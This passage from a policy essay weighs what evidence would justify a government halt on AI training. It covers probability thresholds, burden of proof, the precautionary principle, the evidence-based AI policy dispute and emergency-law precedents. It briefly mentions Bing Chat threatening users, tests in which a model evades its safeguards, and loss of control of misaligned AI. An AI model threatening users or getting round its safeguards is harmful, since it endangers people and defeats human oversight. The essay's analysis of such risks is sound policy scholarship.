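John Kaplan's formula for the standard of proof, from 1968, has much the same shape as the formula for p*. With G as the badness of a wrongful acquittal and I as that of a wrongful conviction, Kaplan's threshold for convicting can be written as

I / (I + G).

Kaplan's formula can be applied to a halt by replacing I with R and G with e × L, the average loss the halt would prevent if catastrophe were otherwise certain. In the worked case, the formula would give 1 million / 81 million, or 1.23%, compared with 1.25%.

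The small difference arises because Kaplan's court wrongs the defendant only if he is innocent, whereas a halt overrides rights whether or not the danger is real. The difference grows when the measure achieves little. If R equals e × L, for example, Kaplan's formula gives 50%, but p* is 100%.

Both thresholds fall as the harm from inaction rises. *Punishment and Moral Risk* (2018) mentions 99% as a possible criminal standard, which on Kaplan's formula means that a wrongful conviction is 99 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. For the halt, wrongly failing to act is 80 times as bad as wrongly acting, so a probability of little more than 1% is enough.

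Courts don't lower the standard of proof when the alleged crime is worse. If they did, it would be easier to convict someone of planning a massacre than of stealing a car, and people accused of the worst crimes would have the least protection. Dworkin's objection to a standard that shifts with the stakes also applies to the threshold p*, though a legislature could weaken this objection by requiring strong evidence that the probability is above 1.25%.

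### Tiny probabilities of enormous harm

Eight billion includes only people alive today. If we also count ten million billion people who might live in the future and leave the other figures unchanged, the threshold falls to one in 100 million. Almost any frightening story about AI would meet that threshold, so the government could use such stories to justify nearly any restriction that might help a little.

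Philosophers call this fanaticism. In the formula, it means that for any right of finite weight and any probability above zero, some loss is large enough to justify overriding the right. A government could avoid much of the problem by counting only people who exist. If its reason for acting is to protect the right to life, people who will never be born arguably have no such right. With L fixed at eight billion and R at one million, the probability of catastrophe would have to be at least 0.0125% to justify even a measure that removed all of the risk.

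A more general reply is to cap the moral weight of good consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral uncertainty gives an example in which saving lives is never worth more than 100 units, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000 units. It is then always wrong to do something certain to kill an innocent person, but permissible to run a risk of up to 10% of killing one in order to save enough others. In the threshold formula, the cap would replace L once L exceeded it, and the threshold would stop falling.

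But a limit means that saving one person counts for less if others have already been saved, which is hard to explain to that person. It also has the strange implication that, for a large enough group, a 50% chance of saving them is better than a 49.5% chance of saving any larger number, even a million times as many. A limit on losses encourages gambling, because once things are bad enough, making them worse hardly counts.

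The limit can even go against everyone's interests. Suppose a government can either save one person, picked at random from eight billion, or take a one-in-eight-billion chance of saving all of them and giving each a slightly better life. Each person has the same chance of rescue either way, and the rescue is better under the second option, so everyone has reason to prefer it. Yet the second option gives up saving one life for certain in exchange for a minute chance of a vast benefit, which is the kind of choice the limit was meant to rule out.

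The other common reply is to ignore probabilities below some very low threshold. The threshold is arbitrary, and officials could stay below it by splitting one danger into several smaller ones, just as the firefighter did with the weather. Small risks also add up. If a regulator ignored any risk below one in 10,000 and approved 10,000 independent training runs, each just below that threshold, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63%.

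Accepting fanaticism also has serious problems. Someone who accepts it can end up valuing a gamble more than any of its possible results, and would sometimes give something up to avoid learning how it turned out. Every view about tiny probabilities seems to have serious problems.

Even the lower of the disputed forecasts is one in 250, and few people would ignore that chance of being killed. But the decision depends on the probability that the measure itself prevents the catastrophe, which is p × e. For a measure that removes 1% of the risk, this is one in 25,000 on the lower forecast and one in 1,000 on the higher. If a measure works only through a long chain of uncertain steps and removes a thousandth of 1% of the risk, the probability is one in 25 million on the lower forecast and one in a million on the higher. Supporters of such a measure would be relying on a tiny probability even if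 the higher forecast were correct.

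## Who carries the burden of proof?

Suppose an official has worked out that a halt on AI training is justified only if the risk of catastrophe is at least 1.25%, but can't tell whether the true risk is above or below that. The decision then depends on who carries the burden of proof, and that could matter more than any of the forecasts.

### The case for putting it on the state

John Stuart Mill wrote that the burden of proof lies with those who are against liberty. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor apply much the same idea to AI, arguing that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Someone who publishes odds on the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because anyone can ignore them. But citizens can't ignore a law, so an official who restricts them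 because of a forecast must be able to explain the forecast, and that explanation has to come from the forecaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the burden of proof is asymmetric. People who want restrictions must justify their risk estimates and answer the suspicion that these are too high, while critics need not show that the estimates aren't too low. The burden comes from proposing restrictions, not from pessimism, so if anyone ever proposed restrictive policies based on low estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor would want equal scrutiny of underestimation.

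They state the principle more than they argue for it. The argument comes from public reason, a tradition in political philosophy whose best-known defender was John Rawls. Rawls began from the idea that citizens are free and equal and share the law's power to coerce. Intelligent, sincere people will always disagree about religion and how to live, because the evidence is complex and their experiences lead them to weigh it differently. A majority that imposes its own creed on the rest no longer treats them as equals. So the state owes every reasonable citizen a justification they could accept without first adopting somebody else's worldview.

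Rawls was thinking of religion more than of forecasts, but he extended the idea to factual claims. He thought citizens should rely on common sense and uncontroversial science when deciding the most basic political questions. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are very controversial, and the 2023 collaboration between sceptics and worried experts traced much of their disagreement to differences in worldview.

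But if the principle applied to every law, it would stop governments from doing most of what they do. Central banks, for example, put people out of work by raising interest rates on the basis of models that some good economists reject. Rawls applied his strict requirement only to constitutional essentials and basic justice. Reasonable people can also reject the belief that AI is safe, so public reason supports Narayanan and Kapoor only if allowing a company to train a model needs less justification than forbidding it. That is plausible for most activities, but less so where the state has a duty to protect people's lives from dangers that others create. A parent who fears that AI will kill her children can complain that the state left them exposed because of a controversial belief.

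In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrast requiring a licence to build certain models, which restricts freedom, with increasing funding for defences, which does not. They see no way to quantify the harm of violating the legitimacy principle. They argue that policymakers should prefer measures that people with very different values can accept, and that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them prove false. In their view, transparency rules and whistleblower protections meet these criteria, but limits on who may build powerful AI do not, because they would concentrate power and be very hard to enforce.

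They also call a catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. But the astronomers knew what to measure and had seven years to do it. Nobody has proposed an observation that would settle the question about AI as clearly.

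By May 2026 their position looked more like a sliding scale. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but say it needs a stronger justification. The justification must be stronger if a measure responds to anticipated harm, if it burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software, a technology that later became the basis of online banking, and investigated a programmer for releasing some.

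Their point about responsibility applies better to misuse than to loss of control. When a company's model helps a terrorist, someone else carries out the attack, but a company that loses control of its own system is about as directly responsible as anyone could be. If a legislature passed a halt to prevent loss of control, the halt would require stronger evidence only because it was precautionary.

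### A right not to be put at risk

The opposite argument starts from the people who might die. In *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, Martin Smith (2024) imagines someone playing Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger. The chamber turns out to be empty, and the stranger never finds out. Nobody is harmed, yet the player seems to have infringed the stranger's rights. A bystander could rightly have used force to stop him, and no amount of fun would have justified what he did.

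A right not to be exposed to risk does not adequately explain why it is wrong to play Russian roulette on a stranger. If the right covered every risk, it would forbid making toast, which has a chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. If it covered only risks above one in 500,000, it would not forbid playing with a gun picked at random from 100,000 six-shooters, only one of which holds a single bullet. The stranger's risk would then be one in 600,000, but the act would still be outrageous.

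A threshold also gives people a reason to spread a risk around. Someone who dumps a toxic chemical in a pond may expose one neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river instead, a million people may each face a one-in-a-million chance. No one's individual risk is above the threshold, but the chance that at least one person is harmed is about 63%.

Smith's solution is to distinguish risk as a matter of probability from risk that depends on how much special explanation the harm would need. If a toaster kills the neighbour, people will ask what went wrong, but if the revolver fires, nothing has gone wrong, since the bullet had to be somewhere. Smith proposes that people have a right against acts that could harm them without anything abnormal happening. Roulette infringes this right however many revolvers there are, and making toast doesn't. Spreading the risk across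 a group doesn't avoid the infringement, because if it would be normal for someone in the group to be harmed, there must be a particular member for whom it would be normal.

With a simple probability threshold of one in 500,000, AI developers would fail even on the sceptics' figure. A 0.4% risk is one in 250, which is 2,000 times the threshold and about the same as picking from 42 revolvers. That figure covers all AI development until 2100, so a single company could claim a smaller share, but even a hundredth of it would be 20 times too high. (Smith picked the threshold only for illustration, and a higher one would be easier to meet.)

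On Smith's account, the size of the probability estimate doesn't settle the question. Sceptics could argue that an AI catastrophe would need considerable explanation, because many safeguards would have to fail at once. Their opponents could answer that developers can't fully control which goals their systems acquire, so harmful goals are among the normal results of training. Smith's theory can't show which side is right, but it lets them argue about how a catastrophe would come about, which is more useful than arguing about a percentage.

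Sven Ove Hansson also starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, and he requires whoever creates a danger to show that it is part of a fair system of risk-taking. Motorists can usually show this, since they endanger one another and all use the roads. AI companies could point to new medicines, but most of the people they expose impose no comparable risk in return. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson adds that for non-experts, the chance that the experts are wrong may be the main part of a technology's risk, so a low expert estimate might not meet the burden of proof.

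A government that stops someone from playing Russian roulette on strangers overrides no right, because nobody has a right to do that. If AI development resembles roulette, a halt would override rights much less than its critics suppose, but it would override them a good deal if development is as safe as making toast. Nobody has the evidence that would show which comparison is right.

### Does precaution forbid itself?

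Strong forms of the precautionary principle would write this burden into policy. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes the principle as shifting the burden of proof to those who promote a technology. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines how that might happen in stages. Companies would first notify the government of their largest training runs, later submit a risk assessment before each run, and perhaps eventually need approval, as they do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A run would not go ahead unless regulators were assured that the risk was low enough.

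Philosophers disagree about what the precautionary principle means. According to Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, they agree mainly that it calls for special precaution when the science is uncertain and people's actions could cause a catastrophe. He thinks AI is arguably a danger for which we lack even rough comparisons of likelihood, and that experts would readily admit their figures are guesses. For such cases he suggests comparing the worst outcome of each choice, or keeping options open until we know more.

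The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle forbids every course of action. Banning a pesticide may let malaria spread. Slow drug approval protects some patients from side effects while others die waiting. If nobody may take an unproven risk, a regulator may neither regulate nor decline to regulate. Sunstein thought people find the principle helpful only because they notice vivid or novel dangers and overlook the dangers of the alternative.

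One objection to a halt on AI training is that it would delay useful medicines and could hand the lead to a more reckless developer. The government can't prove that a halt is safe any more than developers can prove that their models are.

One reply is to apply the principle only to catastrophes, and Sunstein himself accepted a version of this. Delayed medicines would then count as an ordinary harm, but a reckless rival's AI would still be a possible catastrophe. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds that a version of the principle must not recommend a precaution that it would also rule out. To apply his test, an official has to decide how much evidence a danger needs before it counts. If a plausible story is enough, the principle forbids both the halt and the technology. If only well-supported dangers count, the official again has to compare the evidence about AI with the evidence about the halt.

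Sunstein's objection seems decisive against using precaution alone to choose policies, but it is weaker against a rule about who has to produce the evidence. A regulator can require a developer to make the case for a model's safety without treating every gap in that case as proof of danger. The standard of proof matters as much as the burden, since no amount of testing could show that a model will never contribute to a catastrophe. A regulator who demanded such proof would in effect be imposing a ban.

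### Uncertainty on both sides

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, which seems hard to reconcile with their doubts about forecasting. A commenter on AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter that carried the essay, asked how they could know this if nobody can forecast the risk. The question is fair, because showing that a restriction would make catastrophe more likely, or that it would do no harm, requires comparing two futures that are both hard to predict.

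Uncertainty alone therefore favours neither side. The burden is asymmetric because of a moral premise, that the state needs a better reason to restrict people than to leave them alone. Narayanan and Kapoor could keep that premise even if they withdrew their claim about increased risk.

The same reader also objected that Narayanan and Kapoor, who want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, could equally ask for policies that are adequate if the risk is high. A duty to report incidents meets the first demand but probably doesn't meet the second on its own. Another reader imagined reliable news that aliens would reach the Earth in twenty years. There would be no past cases and little theory to go on, yet it would be odd to do nothing until somebody proved that the aliens were hostile.

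Any presumption against intervention also needs an account of what non-intervention is. For an asteroid, the baseline is the path it will follow if nobody deflects it. For climate change, it is roughly the emissions to expect without policies to cut them. AI is harder, as one commenter pointed out. Without human activity there would be no AI and so no risk, and companies already work on making their systems controllable because customers want products that do as they are told. That makes it difficult to say what "no mitigation" would look like. (Another commenter replied that factory farmers don't want all their cows to die either, and nobody takes this to mean that they treat them well.)

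A government choosing between two policies needs to know only the difference in risk between them, and its estimate for each can include what companies would do anyway. The first commenter therefore goes too far in concluding that probabilities are useless for AI risk.

The lack of a baseline weakens arguments about who carries the burden of proof. Companies train models under laws that protect their data centres and enforce their contracts, so the state is already involved. A halt to training needs justifying if the baseline is what companies may lawfully do today, whereas the training itself needs justifying if the baseline is a population that nobody has put at risk. Choosing between these baselines means deciding which rights developers and the public have, and better measurement of the risk can't settle that.

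### Why a high number may not be enough

A high probability may not be enough to discharge the burden of proof, whoever carries it. The rodeo case, in which 501 of 1,000 spectators had not paid, suggests this, but its probability of 50.1% is barely above half. In another standard example, 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard attack and kill a guard while the other hides, and nobody can tell which one hid. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be guilty, yet convicting one of them on that basis alone seems wrong. Many people would be more willing to convict on the word of an eyewitness who was no more than 96% reliable.

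Judith Jarvis Thomson explained the difference by causation. The defendant's actions help cause the witness's report but have no such connection with the headcount. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher suggested that good evidence should be sensitive to the truth. If this prisoner had been innocent, the witness would probably not have named him, but the figure of 96% would have been the same. They also argued that if courts convicted on the headcount, a prisoner in the yard would gain nothing by staying out of the fight.

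A general forecast of AI catastrophe has the same defect. A 10% estimate for the whole industry is the same for a company that tests its models thoroughly and for one that doesn't test them at all. A government that stopped both companies because of that estimate alone would give neither a reason to be careful.

The forecast is also weaker than the headcount in one respect, because the 96% comes from counting, while forecasters' estimates may depend mostly on what they believed beforehand, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect. If so, worried forecasters probably wouldn't have given a lower number even if AI were safe, and sceptics probably wouldn't have given a higher one even if it were dangerous.

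The comparison with courts has limits, because governments routinely rely on statistics when they make general rules. A speed limit restricts careful drivers too, and nobody has to prove that a particular driver would have crashed. Quarantine may confine many travellers who turn out to be healthy. These measures don't condemn anyone, and neither does a halt. The puzzle is a reason to require more evidence when a government singles out one company than when it makes a rule for all of them, but it doesn't show that a probability can never justify coercion. In both cases the people affected should be able to examine and contest the grounds for the number. They could do that if it were based on a test in which a particular model evaded its safeguards, but hardly if it were the median of a survey.

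### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

These questions became a public dispute in 2024, when California was considering Senate Bill 1047, on the safety of advanced AI models. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers, including Narayanan, argued in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* (2024) that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard. The news outlet Transformer noticed a sudden increase in such appeals, many of them from critics of the bill. It took them to imply that governments should leave catastrophic risks alone until they know more. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on empirical evidence.

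Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argued that too high a standard of evidence can keep the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of it and have reasons not to share it. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because the documents could help an opponent in court.

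If the state must prove that AI is dangerous with evidence only developers can gather, developers have an incentive not to gather it. This may be the best argument for putting at least part of the burden of proof on them, and it holds even if one doubts that AI is very dangerous. Courts sometimes shift a burden to the party that has the facts for much the same reason.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Ignorance can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule produces information. They list fifteen process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments and incident reporting. In February 2025 they found no incident-reporting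 duty in force in the United States, but California enacted one that September.

Critics might fear that the information will lead to heavier regulation later. Casper and colleagues answer that it would do so only by persuading people, which is how evidence is supposed to work.

They also compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco industry's tactics, and point out that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that the 2024 essay did not disclose. The undisclosed ties are a reason to read the essay carefully, but they don't refute it. The tobacco comparison is also weaker than it looks, because by the mid-1960s researchers had found much higher rates of lung cancer among smokers, and nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophe.

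In a further *Science* article from July 2025, introduced by Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, Bommasani and colleagues come much closer to the critics. They acknowledge that industries have used demands for evidence to justify inaction, and they recommend testing before release, more disclosure and legal protection for outside researchers. They also favour agreeing in advance on which evidence would lead to which response, so that people who disagree about when the evidence will arrive can still cooperate. Both groups now support rules that produce information, but they have not settled what evidence a substantive rule, such as a halt, would need.

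Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulations and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. On that view, a government can meet its burden of proof before anyone has died. If only observed harm counted, a government could never justify acting to prevent extinction.

Forecasts are harder to classify. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, defends them against Narayanan and Kapoor. Hickman worked for the forecasting site Metaculus and, before that, for the Forecasting Research Institute. Hickman argues in part that everyone makes estimates. Calling a risk "negligible" is a vague estimate, and anyone who claims that restrictions would increase the risk can be asked by how much. Forecasts can also track a changing danger. On Metaculus, the probability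 of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. That is a real success, though the question was resolved within weeks.

Hickman also imagines two people, one who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. The first sees a 1% chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and the second sees an 80% chance. If the attack happened, the first would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand and the second only to 10.2%, so it would mainly change the first person's mind.

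The numbers are also inconsistent. Someone who gives a 1% chance to an attack that would raise her estimate to one in a thousand must now put the risk at one in 100,000 or more, at least ten times what she said. This rather helps Hickman's case, because nobody could have caught the mistake if she had just called the risk negligible.

None of this resolves the complaint about legitimacy, since a forecast can be consistent and useful without giving a developer a reason to accept a halt. But less intrusive measures require less justification. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* holds that even a 1% chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive warrants urgent investigation and investment in precautions. Someone who rejects a halt could still accept that argument. A government could use contested forecasts to decide which companies have to answer questions, then base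 any decision about a halt on their answers.

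## What evidence do emergency exceptions in law demand?

If developers' answers were alarming enough, a government might declare an emergency. Many legal systems let the state do things in an emergency that would otherwise be unlawful, and judges have had to decide how much evidence the state needs first. The leading cases concern terrorists, dams, revolutionaries and truck drivers, but several depended on predictions that informed people disputed.

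### A threat to the life of the nation

Under Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state may derogate from some of its obligations during a war or another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". According to the European Court of Human Rights' guide, the measures must also go no further than the situation strictly requires and must not conflict with the state's other obligations under international law.

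The Court first interpreted these words in 1961, in *Lawless v. Ireland*. Ireland had detained a suspected member of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) without trial for five months in 1957. The level of violence was low, and public institutions were working more or less normally. The Court defined an emergency as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens "the organised life of the community". It held that Ireland had "reasonably deduced" that one existed, because a secret army was operating from Irish territory and damaging relations with the United Kingdom, and its attacks had been increasing since autumn 1956. Ireland therefore didn't have to prove that disaster would follow, but it did have evidence of an active armed group whose attacks were increasing.

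Eight years later, in the Greek case, the European Commission of Human Rights set out four characteristics of such an emergency. It must be actual or imminent, involve the whole nation, and threaten the continuance of organised life. Normal restrictions must also be plainly inadequate to deal with it. Army officers had seized power in Greece in 1967 and then derogated. The Commission examined their evidence and found no emergency.

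The Court has since relaxed the second requirement, so a crisis in one region can be enough. It has accepted emergencies in Northern Ireland, in south-east Turkey and after the attempted Turkish coup of 2016. It rejected Armenia's declaration of an emergency over post-election demonstrations in Yerevan, because the government had not shown that the demonstrations threatened the life of the nation. In most of the cases where the Court accepted an emergency, a great many people had already died. The derogation most like a response to AI risk is one Britain made before any attack on its soil.

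### The Belmarsh detentions

After al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States on 11 September 2001, the British government wanted to detain foreigners whom it suspected of terrorism but could not deport because they might face torture at home. It derogated from the right to liberty, and Parliament took two weeks to pass a law that let the Home Secretary hold such people indefinitely without charge. The law required only reasonable suspicion, which the tribunal that heard the detainees' appeals said fell "some way short of proof even on the balance of probabilities". The government detained sixteen people, several of them in Belmarsh prison in London.

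In *A & Ors v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), nine of them argued before the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, that no emergency existed. Ministers had told Parliament in October 2001 that there was "no immediate intelligence pointing to a specific threat". None of the other 44 members of the Council of Europe had derogated, although al-Qaeda had threatened some of them too.

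Eight of the nine judges nevertheless accepted that there was an emergency. Lord Bingham, who gave the leading opinion, did so "not without misgiving". He reasoned that if Ireland could find an emergency in 1957, Britain could find one in the much more dangerous situation after September 2001. He also gave great weight to the government's judgement, because it was a prediction of what people around the world might do. "Reasonable and informed minds may differ" about such things, he wrote, and a prediction isn't unreasonable merely because the event doesn't happen.

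Some of the eight were less sure. Lord Hope thought that the threat already amounted to an emergency but that an attack was not yet imminent. Lord Scott had "very great doubt" that the threat endangered the life of the nation, and he recalled the faulty intelligence before the invasion of Iraq, but he gave the government the benefit of the doubt.

Lord Hoffmann dissented on this point. He accepted that terrorists were probably planning atrocities in Britain, but thought that even a terrible attack would not threaten "our institutions of government or our existence as a civil community", both of which Nazi Germany had threatened. He thought that laws like the detention law endangered the nation more than terrorists did. He and the majority disagreed about how much harm an emergency requires, so better intelligence about al-Qaeda's plans would not have settled their disagreement.

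The government still lost. Seven judges held that the situation did not strictly require the detentions, and Lord Bingham said that the state had to prove it did. They deferred to the government much less on this question, since courts are used to judging matters of individual liberty. The law covered only foreigners, although nearly half of the people of interest to the authorities over international terrorism were British. If the government could manage British suspects without locking them up, it was hard to see why it needed to lock up foreign ones. Detainees were also free to leave for any country that would take them, and one had gone to France, though Lord Bingham could not see why a dangerous terrorist would stop being dangerous there.

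Less severe measures were available too. The tribunal had released one detainee on bail on condition that he stayed at home, wore an electronic tag, telephoned a security company five times a day and had no computer or mobile phone. Lord Scott thought the government should at least have to show that such monitoring would not be enough.

### Must a state wait for disaster?

British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, so the ruling did not free anyone. The detainees complained to the European Court of Human Rights, where the British government took the unusual step of arguing that its own highest court had been wrong (*A. and Others v. the United Kingdom*, 2009).

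The Court agreed with the majority in London on both points. An emergency must be actual or imminent, but that requirement can't be read "so narrowly as to require a State to wait for disaster to strike". It was enough that al-Qaeda might attack without warning at any time. The Court judges an emergency mainly on the facts known when the state derogated, but it may consider later ones, and it noted the London bombings of July 2005. It also rejected Lord Hoffmann's definition as too narrow and said that an emergency can last for years.

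The Court leaves governments a wide "margin of appreciation", or room for judgement, in deciding whether there is an emergency and how to respond, but its deference has limits. The margin applies to an international court's review of a state, and doesn't require national judges to defer to their own ministers. Where a derogation affects a fundamental right such as liberty, the measure must be a genuine response to the emergency, be fully justified by the circumstances, and have safeguards against abuse. The British detentions failed because they treated foreigners and citizens differently without good reason.

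The London bombings of 7 July showed that a government can be right about a danger and still override people's rights for very little benefit. The attacks confirmed the government's prediction, but they also supported the criticism of its response, because the detention law would not have covered three of the four attackers, who were born in Britain.

The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) set a stricter standard of evidence. International lawyers drafted them to interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has a derogation clause much like Article 15. Each measure must respond to an "actual, clear, present, or imminent danger", and a state may not impose one "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". The state must justify its actions, assess the situation objectively and submit to independent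 review, and its own judgement is not conclusive. The principles do not bind courts, although Lord Bingham quoted them.

The Belmarsh detainees could argue that the government had shown only potential danger. The government answered that al-Qaeda had stated its intentions and shown both the ability and the will to carry them out. On that reading, the two texts are fairly close. A state need not know when or where an attack will happen, but it needs evidence of a particular danger that already exists, not just a plausible account of how one might arise.

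The United Nations text also says states should compensate people who suffer injustice from emergency measures, which is close to what Feinberg thought the hiker owed the cabin's owner. It lists rights that no emergency can suspend, even to save the nation. One is freedom from medical experimentation without free consent, so a government could not declare an AI emergency and then force experimental germline editing on anyone.

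### Perils that are distant but certain

States sometimes break their obligations to one another and plead necessity. Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, allows this only if the breach is the sole way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the other states involved. A state also can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. A government might raise this defence if it seized foreign-owned AI chips in breach of an investment treaty, for example. (No plea of necessity could excuse an illegal attack on another country's data centres, because the ban on aggression has no such exception.)

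The leading case concerns dams that Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros in 1989, partly because it feared for Budapest's drinking water, and later claimed ecological necessity. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that a state's natural environment can be an essential interest, and that a peril is a risk of damage rather than the damage itself. But it required the peril to be established at the relevant time, and held that "the mere apprehension of a possible 'peril'" is not enough. It also held that the state pleading necessity is not the sole judge of whether it has met the conditions.

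The judges accepted that a long-term peril can count as imminent if its realisation, however far off, is not "any less certain and inevitable". A state that learned an asteroid would definitely strike in forty years could presumably act at once.

Hungary's evidence fell far short of this standard. Scientists on the two sides had produced a great deal of conflicting material, and the Court held that serious uncertainties alone could not establish that a peril existed. Hungary also had less drastic options, such as treating the river water before people drank it. It had helped create the situation by agreeing to speed up the project only three months before it suspended work.

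The Commission's commentary on Article 25 softens this a little. Some uncertainty about the future does not rule out necessity, provided that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. So disagreement among experts doesn't by itself defeat a claim of necessity, but a state can't rely on that disagreement as evidence of the peril.

### Gravity discounted by improbability

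American judges once adopted a test for restricting speech that required neither imminent nor certain harm. In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of eleven Communist Party leaders for conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government. Chief Justice Vinson's opinion adopted the test Judge Learned Hand had used when the case was before the appeals court. Under that test, courts should ask "whether the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability," justifies as much interference with speech as is needed to avoid the danger.

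Hand's test is nearly the same calculation as p × e × L ≥ R. L is the gravity of the evil, multiplying by p discounts it for improbability, and R is the invasion of free speech. The test omits e because it assumes the restriction would work. Vinson argued, much as the Strasbourg court later did, that the government need not wait until a coup is about to begin. He also denied that the plotters' chances of success mattered, since even a doomed attempt would do serious damage.

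Justice Jackson voted to uphold the convictions but doubted that judges could apply any such test. They would have to forecast world politics and the fortunes of communism, and he thought their answers would reflect only their political leanings. The test is also weak because a grave enough evil can make up for almost any lack of evidence. The Communist Party was small and unpopular, and no one had shown that it planned to rise on any particular date, but overthrowing the government was such a large harm that a modest probability seemed enough.

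The Court abandoned this approach in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* in 1969. Ohio had convicted Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, of advocating violence after he told a rally that there might be "revengeance" against the government. The Court unanimously reversed, holding that a state may punish such advocacy only if the speaker aims to produce "imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana*, the Court added that advocating illegal action "at some indefinite future time" does not meet the test.

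After *Brandenburg*, the government can no longer use the size of a harm to make up for its low probability or distant date, as *Dennis* allowed. The reason for requiring imminence goes back to a 1927 opinion by Justice Brandeis. He argued that while there is still time to answer a dangerous idea, the remedy is more speech, and only an emergency can justify suppressing it. On this view, imminence matters because it means there is no time left for gentler remedies.

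The older way of thinking has survived for the very largest harms. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop it. Judge Warren reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe press freedom, while wrongly allowing it might lead to nuclear annihilation, after which nobody could publish anything. He granted the injunction. Some months later a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court ruled on his reasoning.

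### Clear and convincing proof of future danger

In *Addington v. Texas*, the US Supreme Court required at least clear and convincing evidence before a state could confine someone to a mental hospital. The case concerns the standard of proof, not the timing of the harm. Texas had committed Addington temporarily seven times since 1969. After he was arrested for threatening his mother, she asked for him to be committed indefinitely. A jury heard that he suffered from delusions, had threatened both his parents and had assaulted people in hospital. Two psychiatrists testified that he was probably dangerous.

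In *Addington*, the Court gave no figure for "clear and convincing" evidence. When Judge Jack Weinstein polled his fellow judges in a New York federal district in 1978, those who gave a number for that standard mostly put it between 60% and 75%. The standard sets how sure a court must be that a person is dangerous, but being dangerous is itself a matter of probability. A jury could be 75% sure that a patient has a one-in-three chance of hurting somebody. *Addington* leaves it to each state's law to set how high the chance of harm must be.

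The Court also assumed there would be evidence about the particular person. Nobody asked it to confine Addington merely because some share of people with his diagnosis become violent.

### Canada's Emergencies Act

Canada's Parliament passed the Emergencies Act in 1988 to replace the much broader War Measures Act. To declare a public order emergency, the federal cabinet must have reasonable grounds to believe that there is a threat to the security of Canada and a national emergency that existing laws can't deal with effectively. In other areas of law, the Supreme Court of Canada has described "reasonable grounds to believe" as more than suspicion but less than the civil standard of proof, with an objective basis in credible information.

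The Canadian government first used the Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022, after protesters against COVID-19 rules had blocked border crossings and brought hundreds of vehicles into Ottawa. The emergency regulations banned some public assemblies and required banks to freeze the accounts of people involved.

The Act borrows a definition of a threat to security that requires serious violence against people or property. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association, et al*, the economic disruption from the blockades was significant but not enough. The director of Canada's intelligence service later told a public inquiry that the protests had not met the definition as his agency applied it, though he had advised the prime minister to use the Act. Justice Paul Rouleau, who led the inquiry, concluded in 2023 that the government had met the threshold,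 but he did so reluctantly and said that reasonable people could disagree.

The Federal Court ruled against the government in January 2024, and the Federal Court of Appeal dismissed its appeal on 16 January 2026. According to a summary in the appeal decision, *2026 FCA 6* (2026), the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a security threat or national emergency existed within the meaning of the Act, or that existing laws were inadequate. The measures had also infringed freedom of expression and the right against unreasonable searches.

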